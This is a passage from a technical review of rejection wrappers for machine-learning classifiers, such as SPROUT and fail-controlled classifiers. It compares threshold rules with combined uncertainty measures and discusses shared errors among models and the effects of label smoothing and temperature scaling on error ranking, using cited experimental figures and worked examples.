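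Both guarantees assume that the calibration data resemble the data in use, but they account differently for chance in which calibration examples are drawn. For a conformal set to miss the right class at most once in 10,000 times, the common version needs at least 9,999 calibration examples, about a third of the number from the 3/n formula. With fewer, the set has to include every class. The conformal guarantee holds on average over all the calibration samples the user might have drawn. With 9,999 examples, about one user in twenty would get a predictor that misses more than 3 times in 10,000. The wrapper's bound, by contrast, is meant to hold, at the stated confidence, for the particular wrapper that goes into the car.

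## Whether several measures catch more errors than one

SPROUT makes classification of labelled tables take about four times as long, while a threshold on the highest class probability adds almost no time. The extra measures are worth the extra time only if they catch errors that the threshold would miss. This needs careful testing, because any wrapper can catch more errors by rejecting more predictions.

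### What a fair test compares

A wrapper that rejects predictions at random catches a fraction φ of the errors, so its residual error is ε(1 − φ). A perfect wrapper rejects wrong predictions first, so its residual error is ε − φ, or 0 if φ is larger than ε. If a classifier is wrong 15% of the time and a wrapper rejects 12% of its predictions, random rejection leaves a residual error of 13.2% and perfect rejection leaves 3%. The first wrapper in the earlier example of 1,000 predictions left 7.5%, a little more than halfway from random to perfect.

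Residual errors are directly comparable when two methods reject the same share of predictions, but published results rarely meet this condition. If method B rejects more predictions than method A, the two can still be compared by the precision of the extra rejections, which is the number of additional errors B catches divided by the number of additional predictions it rejects. B has the lower total penalty only if this precision is higher than c, the penalty for a rejection. If the precision is no higher than the error rate among the predictions A passes, A could have done as well by rejecting more predictions at random.

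Sometimes a study reports one score at two thresholds. A user who applied the stricter threshold to a random half of the inputs and the looser one to the rest would get a rejection rate and a residual error halfway between the reported ones. Other proportions give the other points on the straight line between the two results, so the score can do at least this well at any rejection rate in between.

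Instead of using a wrapper that relies on a checker, the user could also discard the original classifier and output the checker's labels, which requires no rejections.

### SPROUT's results on labelled tables

Zoppi and colleagues give exact figures for two of their 2023 tests on held-out datasets, both of which used tabular network intrusion data. The values for random and perfect rejection follow from the formulas above.

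| | Logistic regression, SDN20 | Decision tree, UNSW-NB15 |
|---|---|---|
| Error without wrapper | 22.63% | 14.8% |
| Rejection rate | 22.64% | 12.4% |
| Residual error, random rejection | 17.5% | 13.0% |
| Residual error, SPROUT | 0% | 7.4% |
| Residual error, perfect rejection | 0% | 2.4% |

On SDN20, SPROUT did almost exactly as well as perfect rejection. On UNSW-NB15, it did about halfway between random and perfect rejection, and for every 100 inputs the system rejected 7.4 wrong answers and 5 right ones.

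The residual error stayed below 10% on all four held-out datasets, while some of the unwrapped classifiers were wrong up to 40% of the time. Like the decision tree, the random forest on UNSW-NB15 and one of the neural networks on MNIST had many needless rejections. In 2026, Khokhar and colleagues described a similar case, a neural network on UNSW-NB15 whose rejection rate was about equal to its error rate. When those two rates are equal, there is one needless rejection for every error that gets through.

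For logistic regression on SDN20, the 2026 paper reports exactly the same error, rejection rate and residual error as the 2023 paper, although the group had since trained five new adjudicators on fewer datasets. The figures probably come from the 2023 experiment, so they don't confirm it independently.

All these results are clearly better than random rejection, but they do not show whether several measures catch more errors than one. Both papers compare the wrapped classifier only with the unwrapped one, and neither reports how a threshold on a single score would have performed at the same rejection rate.

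The group could check this without a new experiment, because its files already contain UM2 for every test prediction. It could sort the UNSW-NB15 predictions by UM2, reject the most doubtful 12.4% and count the remaining errors. If those errors made up less than 7.4% of all predictions, the other ten values would have made the wrapper worse on that dataset.

For some classifiers, the threshold cannot separate right predictions from wrong ones. In *Fail-Controlled Classifiers: A Swiss-Army Knife Toward Trustworthy Systems* (2025), Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues found that decision trees with default settings gave every predicted class a probability of 1. A tree does this if it keeps splitting until each final group contains a single class. UM2 and UM3 are then 0 for every prediction, so a wrapper needs other measures to detect errors. The trees in the SPROUT experiments had tuned settings and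 may have given less extreme probabilities. Logistic regression returns graded probabilities, so a threshold would have been a strong alternative to the wrapper on SDN20.

### Which measures the adjudicator relies on

Both papers report an importance score for each measure. Whenever a tree in a random forest splits the predictions on a measure, the software credits that measure with the improvement in separating right from wrong. It adds up the credits over all the trees and scales them to a total of 100%. Here are the scores for the three adjudicators, added up by type of measure:

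| Source of the measure | Tables with labels | Tables without labels | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with checkers (UM5 to UM7) | 87.2% | 63.6% | 58.6% |
| Class probabilities (UM2, UM3) | 6.3% | 15.3% | 32.7% |
| Input alone (UM1, UM9) | 4.9% | 17.6% | 8.6% |
| Naive Bayes entropy (UM4) | 1.0% | Not used | Not used |
| Labels of similar inputs (UM8) | 0.4% | 3.4% | Not used |

For labelled tabular data, the adjudicator relies mostly on other classifiers. The bagged decision trees of UM7 score highest, at 28.9%, followed by the XGBoost checker of UM5 at 18.9%. The three versions of UM6 each score between 12.8% and 13.8%. On images, the group of neural networks in UM6 scores 47.9%, but the wrapped network's own probabilities also matter considerably.

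The 6.3% does not measure how useful a single score is by itself. When two measures carry much of the same information, the forest may split on whichever separates the predictions slightly better, and that measure receives most of the importance. UM2 could have a low importance and still catch nearly as many errors by itself as all eleven values together. Finding out how much a measure contributes requires retraining the adjudicator without it and comparing the results. In 2023 the group left this test of the slower measures for future work.

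The scores are also averages over the rows the adjudicator learned from. UM1 is meant for novel inputs, like the new attack in record C. But the rows came from random splits of each dataset, so nearly every kind of attack in the held-back part also appeared in the training part, and there were few cases where UM1 could help. An adjudicator trained on tasks with some attacks missing from the training part might rely on UM1 more.

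This way of computing importance tends to favour measures with many possible values, which puts UM8 at a further disadvantage because it can take only 20 (0 to 19 matching neighbours). Still, UM8 has an importance of 0.4% and is among the slowest measures to compute, so it is the obvious one to try removing first.

Comparisons between columns are less reliable than comparisons within a column. The image adjudicator uses XGBoost, which by default averages the credit per split instead of adding it up. The scores for tables with labels are also identical to the last digit in 2023 and 2026, despite the new training.

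### Whether a better checker should replace the classifier

If checking for agreement with other classifiers catches most of the errors, a user may wonder why those classifiers shouldn't simply replace the black box. The case with two classes and a single checker shows when this objection holds.

Suppose the wrapper rejects a prediction whenever the checker disagrees with it. The classifier is wrong on a share ε of inputs, the checker on a share κ, and both on a share d. With only two classes, two wrong labels are always the same label, so the wrapper passes exactly those shared errors:

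residual error = d

rejection rate = (ε − d) + (κ − d)

rejection precision = (ε − d) / (ε + κ − 2d)

The rejection precision is above 50% exactly when κ is smaller than ε. So if most of the rejected predictions were wrong, the checker is more accurate than the original classifier, and the user could have used the checker's labels without rejecting any predictions.

The wrapper can still be the better choice. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 15% of inputs and the checker on 8%.

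| Errors shared, d | Rejection rate | Residual error with wrapper | Error of checker alone | Wrapper has lower penalty if c is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% (independent errors) | 20.6% | 1.2% | 8% | 0.33 |
| 5% | 13% | 5% | 8% | 0.23 |
| 8% (all of the checker's errors) | 7% | 8% | 8% | Never |

In the middle row, the classifier and the checker disagree on 13% of inputs. Of those 13 percentage points, the classifier is wrong on 10 and the checker on 3. Using the checker's answer instead of rejecting these inputs avoids 13 points of rejections but adds 3 points of errors, so rejecting is better only if c is below 3/13. In the bottom row, the checker is right whenever the two disagree, so rejecting gains nothing.

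The wrapper passes a label when the two models agree, so it passes the same labels whichever one is called the classifier. When the two disagree, the user does have to decide whether to reject the input or trust the better model.

SPROUT's perfect result on SDN20 is open to this objection. Logistic regression is a simple method, and the XGBoost checker learned from the same data. A wrapper that catches all of logistic regression's errors with almost no false alarms must have very good information about the right answers. XGBoost alone might have removed most of the 22.63% error with no rejections. Zoppi and colleagues show XGBoost's error on SDN20 only as a bar in a chart and do not discuss replacing logistic regression with it.

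In other situations, there are good reasons to add a wrapper rather than replace the classifier. A manufacturer may have a certified classifier, or a contract that fixes which one it uses. A wrapper can only withhold labels, so it never adds a wrong one. Replacing the classifier in the middle row, by contrast, introduces errors on 3% of inputs that the old classifier got right. The supplier may also have trained the classifier on far more data than the user has. The checker is then likely to be the weaker model, and most rejections are false alarms, but its disagreement can still be a useful warning if errors are much worse than rejections.

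The comparison is still worth making. If the checker's labels are already available for every prediction, measuring how often they are right adds only one line to the results table.

### One threshold compared with a combined wrapper

Zoppi and colleagues in Florence included a single-score competitor in their 2024 study, which introduced the term "fail-controlled classifiers". They used three tabular datasets: CICIDS18 (network attacks), MetroPT (air and oil leaks in a control system) and ARANCINO (software errors). Each classifier had to tell normal data from anomalies. To simulate unexpected inputs, they removed some kinds of anomaly from the training data but kept them in the test data, where they made up 20%, 12% and 8% of the inputs respectively.

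They compared three ways of rejecting:

- The probability threshold rejects a prediction if its highest class probability is low. The group set it to reject 15% of the validation data, though on the test data the share ranged from about 4% to 21%.
- The input detector is a small model that judges whether an input is of an unknown kind. The group calls it an input checker, but it does not offer a second opinion on the label as SPROUT's checkers do.
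- The combined wrapper rejects if the threshold or the detector does.

The combined wrapper is much simpler than SPROUT because it applies an "any measure" rule to two measures and has no trained adjudicator. The table gives the residual errors for a random forest with a decision tree as the detector, and the rejection rates in brackets.

| | CICIDS18 | MetroPT | ARANCINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wrapper | 12.33% | 12.57% | 6.34% |
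| Probability threshold | 3.90% (9.71%) | 11.44% (3.83%) | 4.58% (10.09%) |
| Input detector | 2.38% (23.14%) | 0.12% (12.53%) | 2.54% (7.92%) |
| Combined wrapper | 2.25% (24.45%) | 0.10% (15.25%) | 1.64% (16.44%) |

The combined wrapper always has the lowest residual error because it rejects everything that either part rejects. On CICIDS18, it rejects 14.7 percentage points more predictions than the threshold alone and catches 1.65 points more errors. Of the extra predictions it rejects, 11% are errors, compared with 4% if predictions were rejected at random, so the detector adds information. But the combined wrapper is better than the threshold alone only if an error is at least nine times as bad as a rejection. A stricter threshold could also have rejected 24.45% of the predictions, as the combined wrapper does, but the study does not report how many errors would have remained.

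The detector alone provides most of the gain on CICIDS18 and MetroPT. On CICIDS18, adding the threshold to the detector rejects another 1.3% of predictions and catches another 0.13 points of errors. On MetroPT, only about one in 100 of the added rejections is a wrong prediction. The results on these two datasets show that one measure can be much better than another, which doesn't imply that several are better than one.

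ARANCINO comes closer to supporting the combination. With a fixed threshold of 0.8, the combined wrapper rejects 10.31% of predictions and leaves an error of 1.97%. The percentile threshold alone rejects 10.09% and leaves an error of 4.58%. The combination also improves on the detector. It rejects 2.4 percentage points more predictions, and 24% of those extra rejections are wrong predictions, compared with less than 3% if predictions were rejected at random.

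#### When the threshold fails and when it wins

On MetroPT, the threshold can do worse than random rejection. With XGBoost as the classifier, it rejected 12.79% of predictions and left an error of 11.43%. Rejecting the same number at random would have left 10.96%. XGBoost's training data contained no oil leaks, and it apparently labelled most of them "normal" with high probability, the same kind of confident error as record C. The threshold therefore rejected other, mostly correct predictions first.

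Logistic regression on CICIDS18 is the opposite case, where one score leaves less error than two measures at the same rejection rate. The study reports two threshold settings for the score. One rejects 11.32% of predictions and leaves an error of 18.80%, and the other rejects 62.12% and leaves 1.70%. Choosing randomly between the two settings so as to reject 34.4% would leave about 11.0%. The combined wrapper with the decision tree also rejects 34.4% but leaves 13.5%, because most of the predictions its detector rejects were right.

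On pictures, the threshold also had the better balance between catching errors and keeping right answers. For one network that classified flowers, 58% of the threshold's rejections were wrong predictions, compared with 36% and 22% for the two combined wrappers. On another collection, a network called AlexNet misclassified 40.8% of the pictures. The threshold roughly halved that error rate and reduced the share of right answers from 59.2% to 50.8%. A combined wrapper cut the error rate to 13.9% but left right answers for only 33.7% of the pictures. The extra pictures it rejected contained about as many errors as a random selection from those the threshold accepted would have.

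The group made some of these test pictures unusual by rotating them, changing their colours or adding noise. Zoppi and colleagues note that a robust classifier may still label such inputs correctly. When it does, a detector that flags them raises false alarms.

#### What the input detector had learned

The detector's success on MetroPT is hard to explain without knowing its training data. A decision tree that separates known from unknown inputs has to learn from examples of both. The study describes how the group withheld oil leaks from the classifiers, but not where the detector's examples of unknown inputs came from.

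The detector may have seen the withheld anomalies during training, since the share of inputs it rejected closely matches the anomalies' share of the test data. On MetroPT, anomalies made up 12% of the test data and the detector rejected 12.53% of the inputs. Of those rejected inputs, 99.4% were errors by the random forest. On ARANCINO, anomalies made up 8% and the detector rejected 7.92%. A random forest trained without oil leaks missed nearly all of them. It would be surprising if a single decision tree, also trained without them, could identify them so accurately.

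If the detector did learn from oil leaks, it had information that the classifier and the threshold lacked. The drop from 11.44% to 0.10% would then mostly measure the value of having examples of the new failure. An owner with such examples should add them to the classifier's own training data. The group's published code should show whether the detector learned from oil leaks.

The comparison in the 2025 follow-up by Khokhar and colleagues is no fairer. Its only single-score method is a fixed threshold of 0.8, which rejects just 0.1% of the random forest's predictions on CICIDS18 and leaves the error at 12.3%. The percentile threshold had reduced that error to 3.90% a year earlier. The combined wrappers' large lead in the follow-up is therefore partly due to the weak fixed threshold.

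### Errors that several models share

The follow-up is more useful for measuring d, the share of inputs that two models both get wrong, which Khokhar and colleagues call the double fault. They measured it for pairs of classifiers that already had a rejection method, so it counts only errors that both would have let through. The last column of the table is the product of the two residual errors, which is roughly the double fault expected if the errors were independent.

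| Pair | Residual error of each | Both wrong | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables: decision tree and logistic regression, each with a threshold | 10.4% and 8.4% | 6% | 0.9% |
| Tables: random forest with a detector, XGBoost with a combined wrapper | 2.7% and 2.6% | 3% (rounded) | 0.07% |
| Images: DenseNet and InceptionV3, each with a threshold | 5.1% and 6.5% | 4% | 0.3% |
| Images: AlexNet and VGG11, each with a combined wrapper | 5.6% and 7.0% | 4% | 0.4% |

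The random forest and XGBoost shared nearly all the errors that got through, partly because both are built from decision trees and had the same type of input detector. But AlexNet and VGG11 are different networks with different detectors, and about two-thirds of the errors that AlexNet let through were also errors for VGG11.

With more than two classes, two models can both be wrong and still disagree, for instance if one labels a tulip a rose and the other labels it a daisy. A wrapper that compares their labels would catch that error. The double fault therefore overstates how many errors a checker misses on images, but not on these tables, which have only two classes.

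Shared errors limit what extra checkers can achieve. If three checkers were each wrong on 8% of inputs and their errors were independent, all three would be wrong together on only 0.05% of inputs. But if a new kind of attack makes up 4% of inputs and fools every model trained without it, all three are wrong together on at least 4%, and adding a fourth checker trained on the same data does not help with those inputs.

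In the experiments, the decision tree, random forest and XGBoost all had an error rate of 12.3% on CICIDS18 and 12.6% on MetroPT, so they probably failed on the same withheld anomalies. One of SPROUT's three UM6 groups consists of these three methods. If they all gave such an anomaly the same wrong label, their agreement would look like strong evidence that the label is right.

In practice, it is better to combine models that fail on different inputs, even if some are less accurate. Khokhar decides which components to combine using the double fault and how often components disagree or both reject. In the 2025 experiments, a vote among components chosen this way had the lowest residual error overall, but on tabular data it gave fewer right answers than the random forest alone.

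#### Correcting errors instead of rejecting them

With two classes, a rejection can also indicate which label is right. If 99.4% of the rejected labels are wrong, the opposite label is right in 99.4% of those cases. Reversing every label that the MetroPT detector rejected for the random forest would leave an error of about 0.2%, with no rejections.

The group's stacking method learned to do something similar. It gave the outputs and confidence scores of five wrapped classifiers to a random forest, which chose the final label. It was almost perfectly accurate on MetroPT because the forest learned that a rejection usually meant an anomaly. A rejection is less informative in tasks with many classes, since knowing that the label "rose" is wrong does not identify the flower.

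Logistic regression and other simple models did badly as the final stage, whereas Ting and Witten found the opposite for ordinary stacking. Their final stage received class probabilities, while this one received labels and rejections, whose meaning depends on which model produced them. A user with few labelled examples should probably try both simple and more complex models as the final stage.

### Evidence from other studies

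Holding one measure constant is a direct way to test whether a second adds anything. *Towards Safe Machine Learning for CPS* (2019) does this for cyber-physical systems, meaning machines under software control. One of its tasks is to choose among four movements for a robot from the readings of 24 sensors. The study takes the classifier's high-probability predictions and splits them into two groups by a second score, which depends only on the input. The groups had similar average probabilities, but the predictions with a high second score were more accurate. A threshold on the classifier's probability cannot separate the two groups. The test shows that the second score contains extra information, but not how many more errors a wrapper would catch by using it.

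*Bringing Machine Learning Classifiers Into Critical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sayin, Zoppi and colleagues, 2025) tested combinations of rejection methods on tabular datasets for failure prediction, intrusion detection and error detection. It reports that combining several methods gave a favourable trade-off between accuracy, rejection rate and cost. The evaluation assigns a cost to each rejection, so a method cannot score well merely by rejecting more. With these costs included, the best classifier was often not the one that scored best on standard measures. This is a reason to choose the classifier and the wrapper together when the owner is free to choose both.

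Research on images is less encouraging for elaborate methods. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2023) tested a range of confidence scores on ordinary pictures, altered pictures and pictures of new classes. None reliably beat the highest class probability across all these conditions. The 2026 literature review mentioned earlier, in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, reached much the same conclusion. However, such comparisons mostly test single scores, so they are weaker evidence against a trained combination that includes the highest class probability as an input.

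Rottmann, Colling and colleagues (2020) tested a combination of measures in *Prediction Error Meta Classification in Semantic Segmentation*. A segmentation network labels every pixel of a picture, for example as road, car or pedestrian. They computed several measures for each connected patch of pixels with the same label, including the average entropy of its pixels and its size. A simple model then learned to use these measures to identify patches that matched no real object. The combination detected false patches better than entropy alone. A patch gives a wrapper more information than a single label does, because the uncertainty may be concentrated at its edge or spread throughout, and a very small patch is more likely to be spurious.

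## Whether the wrapper can ignore how the classifier was trained

Training can go wrong if, for example, developers choose uninformative features or the classifier underfits or overfits its training data. Zoppi and colleagues argue that SPROUT is "not directly impacted by these problems" because it treats the classifier as a black box. Khokhar and colleagues likewise describe the adjudicator as "completely decoupled" from the classifier.

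Independence from training can mean three different things:

- Interface: the wrapper can run without any information about the classifier's training.
- Logic: for a finished classifier, the best rejection rule depends only on what the classifier predicts, not on how it came to predict it.
- Performance: the wrapper works equally well however the developers trained the classifier.

The interface and logic claims are true. The performance claim does not follow from them, and studies of neural networks contradict it.

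### Why the interface and logic claims hold

SPROUT's interface does not depend on how the classifier was trained, because SPROUT calls only two of the classifier's functions, one for labels and one for class probabilities. Most of SPROUT's uncertainty measures also need task data, but the user can supply it.

Training can affect the wrapper only through the classifier's outputs. If a huge lookup table returned the same label and probabilities as a neural network for every possible input, the two classifiers would make the same errors, and every uncertainty measure would have the same value for both. Any wrapper would therefore treat them identically, even if the network took a month to train and the table was copied from it.

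*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* writes this out for two classes. If η(x) is the probability that input x belongs to class 1, the probability that classifier h is right about x is

η_h(x) = η(x) if h predicts class 1

η_h(x) = 1 − η(x) if h predicts class 0

The best rule rejects x when 1 − η_h(x) exceeds c, the penalty for a rejection. Nothing in these formulas refers to training.

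Information about training can still be useful when test data are scarce. A buyer who learns that a road-sign classifier was trained only on daytime photographs has good reason to test it at night. With plenty of labelled photographs from day and night, the buyer could measure the difference in performance directly and would not need to know about the training.

The performance claim is different because it compares classifiers with different outputs. A change in training can alter which predictions are wrong and how well the class probabilities separate wrong predictions from right ones.

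The SPROUT experiments don't test the performance claim because the Florence group did not compare well-trained and badly trained versions of the same classifier. It tuned its classifiers carefully, trying 108 combinations of settings for the neural network TabNet. The closest evidence comes from classifiers that learn without labels. SPROUT at least halved their error rates but caught fewer errors than it did for other classifiers. Khokhar and colleagues attribute this mainly to the use of checkers that also learned without labels, and partly to the classifiers' lower accuracy. A direct test would be to train one network several times with different settings, wrap each version, and compare how much the error rate drops at the same rejection rate.

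### What the separation makes possible

Because the interface is small, a company can wrap a classifier it has bought. Separate teams can build the classifier and the wrapper at the same time, and they only have to agree on the two functions. With joint training, a change to the rejection rule may require retraining the classifier.

Replacing the classifier is also easy, because SPROUT fits the measures and loads the adjudicator without using it. A user who switches from a random forest to a neural network can pass the new classifier to the same wrapper without refitting anything. The image version needs a small change if the new network is also one of the checkers.

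However, the experiments always trained the classifier and the measures on the same part of each dataset. A bought classifier has usually learned from the supplier's data, while the buyer's checkers learn from the buyer's. If the supplier had much more data, a larger share of disagreements would be the checker's mistakes than in the experiments, and the ready-made adjudicator would reject too many correct predictions. This case is worth testing separately because bought classifiers are one of the main reasons to want a black-box wrapper.

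### Right-or-wrong labels need new data

As with other forms of stacking, the adjudicator has to learn from predictions on inputs that the classifier was not trained on. The invented figures below illustrate how much this can matter when the classifier has memorised most of its training data and the checker has memorised less.

| | Training data: predictions | Training data: wrong | New data: predictions | New data: wrong |
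|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker agrees | 9,800 | 5 (0.05%) | 8,600 | 430 (5%) |
| Checker disagrees | 200 | 10 (5%) | 1,400 | 840 (60%) |

On the training data, the classifier is right 95% of the time when the checker disagrees with it, because it has memorized the labels. An adjudicator trained on these predictions would learn that disagreement rarely indicates an error. With c = 0.25, it would accept every prediction in the new data, including all 1,270 errors. An adjudicator trained on similar new data would reject the 1,400 predictions the checker disagrees with and let through 430 errors, reducing the total penalty from 1,270 to 780.

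The classifier's confidence is also misleading, because a network that has memorised an example often gives that example's label a probability close to 1.

The Florence group could hold back part of each dataset. Buyers may find this harder, because they often don't know which data the supplier used. A public dataset is risky, since the supplier may have trained on it. Records that the buyer collected after the supplier finished the classifier are safer, as are internal records that the supplier never received.

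Even with a ready-made adjudicator, the user still needs labelled examples to train the checkers and to test the wrapper with this particular classifier.

### A better classifier can leave more errors

Replacing the classifier takes one line of code, but the old test results no longer apply. In the earlier two-class example with a single checker, the classifier is wrong on 15% of inputs, the checker on 8% and both on 5%. The supplier then replaces the classifier with one that uses the same method as the checker.

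| | Old classifier | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Error without wrapper | 15% | 8% |
| Errors shared with the checker | 5% | 6% |
| Rejection rate | 13% | 4% |
| Residual error | 5% | 6% |

The new classifier is much more accurate, but more errors get through the wrapper because the checker makes most of the same mistakes. The rejection rate also falls, so many users would still prefer the new version. The total penalty rises only if an error is more than nine times as bad as a rejection. The supplier's accuracy figures alone would not reveal this trade-off.

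### Label smoothing makes errors harder to spot

Label smoothing is a common training method that often improves accuracy. Normally, a training label gives the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. Label smoothing takes a share α of the correct class's probability and spreads it evenly over all K classes. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the correct class gets 0.91 and each of the others gets 0.01.

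Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, tested how label smoothing affects rejection. They trained ResNet-50s and small vision transformers from scratch on ImageNet's 1,000 classes of photographs, changing only the smoothing strength α between runs of the same architecture. Smoothing slightly reduced the error rate when the networks labelled every image. But when at most 1% of the passed labels were allowed to be wrong, the smoothed networks could pass almost no images.

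In a harder test, they mixed 40,000 photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes and counted the errors among the 10% of predictions with the highest confidence:

| α | Errors in 9,088 predictions, ResNet-50 | Errors in 9,088 predictions, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no smoothing) | 168 | 125 |
| 0.1 | 470 | 260 |
| 0.2 | 774 | 357 |
| 0.3 | 905 | 548 |

The networks were not trained on sketches, which explains part of the increase. But the pattern also appears among the photographs that ResNet-50 was most confident about. It misclassified 1.2% of them without smoothing, 2.3% with α = 0.1 and 3.8% with α = 0.3.

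Xia and colleagues found the same problem in a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. The network labelled part of a pavement as road both with and without smoothing. The unsmoothed version was fairly uncertain about this area, so a threshold could have caught the mistake, but the smoothed version was highly confident.

#### Why smoothing changes the ranking

In theory, label smoothing should not affect which predictions look safest. It turns each true class probability p into (1 − α)p + α/K, which preserves the order of the probabilities, so a network that learned the smoothed values perfectly would rank its predictions as it would without smoothing.

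Real networks learn some kinds of input better than others. Xia and colleagues calculated how smoothing changes the training signal for the predicted class's raw score. If e is the probability that the prediction is wrong, smoothing adds a downward push of

α(1 − e) − α/K

With α = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, smoothing's downward push on the raw score is about 0.095 for a prediction with a 5% chance of being wrong, and about 0.040 for one with a 60% chance. Both predictions can have the same highest probability if the network has learned one kind of input better than the other. In that case, smoothing lowers the safer prediction's raw score more than twice as strongly, so the riskier one starts to look better.

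Entropy and DOCTOR's score deteriorated in much the same way as the highest probability, so both of SPROUT's measures based on the classifier's own probabilities, UM2 and UM3, are vulnerable.

#### How much a repair recovers

Cattelan and Silva's rescaled score brought the smoothed networks close to the unsmoothed ones but made little difference to the unsmoothed networks. Xia and colleagues explain this by comparing predictions with the same highest probability. In smoothed networks, the wrong predictions tended to have higher raw scores, and rescaling lowers the confidence of predictions with higher raw scores.

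A black-box wrapper cannot read the raw scores, but it can often work them out. In a smoothed ResNet-50 that Xia and colleagues examined, the raw scores for each image averaged almost exactly 0. The score for class k is then approximately

z_k = log p_k − (average of log p over all classes)

The repair therefore depends on very small probabilities. The wrapper doesn't receive these if an online service returns only the five most likely classes or rounds small probabilities to 0.

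The repair also fails when there are only two classes, as an earlier section showed. Xia and colleagues trained small networks on two tables with two classes each, one about bank marketing and one about online shoppers. Smoothing again made wrong predictions harder to separate from correct ones, although accuracy hardly changed. The effect was weaker than on images, and there were too few errors to measure it precisely. A wrapper for such a classifier still cannot recover the loss by rescaling, and would need evidence from outside the classifier.

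Smoothing creates a further problem for a ready-made adjudicator. With ten classes and α = 0.1, a network that has learned the smoothed labels perfectly has a UM2 of 0.09 and a UM3 of 0.22 even when there is no doubt about the class. Both values would be 0 without smoothing. An adjudicator trained on unsmoothed classifiers may therefore reject correct predictions, even if the ranking is perfect. A user with a single score can avoid this by setting the threshold on new labelled data, but SPROUT's adjudicator has its thresholds built in.

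### Differences among 523 image classifiers

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, compared 523 pretrained ImageNet classifiers from two public collections. For each one, they measured how often a randomly chosen correct prediction had a higher top probability than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would give 50%. The results ranged from 77% to 88%, with a median of 85%.

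These differences matter a lot when errors have to be rare. One vision transformer could pass 80% of the images with an error rate of 5%, or 47% with an error rate of 1%. EfficientNet-V2-XL could not get its error rate below 5% at any threshold. ViT-B/32-SAM, a second vision transformer, was less accurate overall but stayed below 5% whenever it passed less than half of the images.

Accuracy did not reliably predict these differences. The more accurate networks ranked their errors better in some families and worse in others.

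The classifiers differed in design as well as training, so Galil and colleagues also compared matched pairs that differed only in one training method. Distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate the class probabilities of a teacher network, helped the most. The student usually ranked its errors better than the same network trained without distillation, even when the teacher ranked its own errors badly.

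Distillation helps and label smoothing hurts, although both replace hard labels with softer ones. Galil and colleagues leave the cause open. A plausible explanation is that a teacher gives more probability to classes that resemble the picture, so its soft labels contain information about how difficult the picture is. Label smoothing gives every wrong class the same probability whatever the picture shows.

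Training also mattered for networks of similar design. With similar amounts of data, some ways of training vision transformers produced the best rankings in the study, while others produced ordinary ones. Plex L, a large modified transformer trained on a collection of four billion images, scored 87.7%. Eighteen transformers trained on the much smaller ImageNet-21k collection scored higher, including one with only 22 million parameters.

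#### Temperature scaling

Galil and colleagues also tried temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a number T before computing the probabilities. This improved the ranking for most of the networks. The worst families then did almost as well as the mediocre ones, but the order of the families stayed much the same.

The networks that benefited tended to have a T below 1, which means they had been underconfident. Label smoothing causes underconfidence, and Xia and colleagues report that many networks with poor rankings in this study and in Cattelan and Silva's were trained with label smoothing. Developers of public networks mostly tune them for accuracy, so they have little reason to notice poor rankings.

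Cattelan and Silva's rescaling recovered more, and left accuracy as the main difference between networks. The outputs evidently contained the information needed to rank the errors, but the highest probability was a poor measure of it. This is encouraging for wrappers, but the performance claim still fails, because the rescaling requires labelled examples and accuracy itself depends on training.

### What a wrapper can repair

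*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* compares real classifiers with perfect rejection. If a classifier has an accuracy of 85% and passes 90% of its predictions, perfect rejection gives an accuracy of 85/90, or 94.4%, among those it passes. The gap is the difference between this ideal accuracy and the real one at the same rejection rate. The paper identifies five sources of the gap:

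- Noise: even the best possible label is sometimes wrong for the input.
- A limited model: the classifier is too simple to choose the best label everywhere.
- Ranking: the score passes riskier predictions before safer ones.
- Chance: a finite test set gives an imprecise estimate.
- Practical problems: training stops short of the best solution, or the data in use differ from the training data.

A better score can reduce only the ranking error. Suppose a wrapper passes half of all predictions and 6% of those are wrong. If the half with the lowest true risk has an error rate of 2%, a better score could lower the wrapper's error rate by at most 4 percentage points. The other 2 points depend on the task and the classifier.

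The paper also derives an upper limit on the gap by adding up a term for each source. The printed term for a limited model is faulty because it is 0 whenever the classifier predicts class 1, even if that is nearly always wrong. For example, if a classifier always predicts class 1 for inputs that belong 90% of the time to class 0, and it passes 5% of its predictions, the gap is 90 percentage points, but the first three terms add up to 10. The limit works if the term instead compares the classifier's label with the best possible one. The mistake does not affect the definition of ranking error or the experiments.

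The experiments used three networks of increasing size on CIFAR-100, small photographs in 100 classes. Larger networks had smaller gaps. For each size, the researchers compared the highest probability with three alternatives:

| Method | Possible after training? | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Yes | Almost none |
| Self-adaptive training, which adjusts doubtful labels during training | No | Slight reduction |
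| Average of five separately trained networks | Only by training more networks | Largest reduction |

Temperature scaling made the probabilities more accurate on average, but it rarely changes which of two predictions looks safer. It never does so with two classes, and with three or more it does so only for particular combinations of scores. For example, the three-class raw scores (−2, −3, −3) and (0, −0.1, −3) give top probabilities of 0.576 and 0.512. At a temperature of T = 3, these become 0.411 and 0.428, so the second prediction now looks safer.

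This result seems to contradict the larger benefit that Galil and colleagues found. The most likely reason is that their public networks came from many training recipes, some of which made the networks underconfident. Temperature scaling can partly correct underconfidence but does little for a network without it.

The success of averaging supports SPROUT's use of other classifiers as checkers, since both methods use information that a single network lacks. However, it does not test SPROUT directly, because averaging also changes the predicted labels.

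The paper also suggests checking whether a second model can predict a classifier's errors better than the classifier's own confidence does. If it can, the ranking can still improve; otherwise, a wrapper has little to add. A wrapper may therefore look most impressive around a badly trained classifier, so a large drop in error is not evidence that the combination is better than a well-trained classifier with a simple threshold.

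### When joint training can do better

Under the cost-based rule, the lowest average penalty any wrapper can achieve around a finished classifier h is the average of min(r_h(x), c), where r_h(x) is the probability that h's label for input x is wrong. Ordinary training is meant to minimise the average of r_h(x), while joint training is meant to minimise the average of min(r_h(x), c). If the model is flexible enough to choose the best label for every input, both lead to the same result, because the classifier with the lowest r_h(x) for every x also has the lowest min(r_h(x), c). A wrapper added later can then do as well as joint training.

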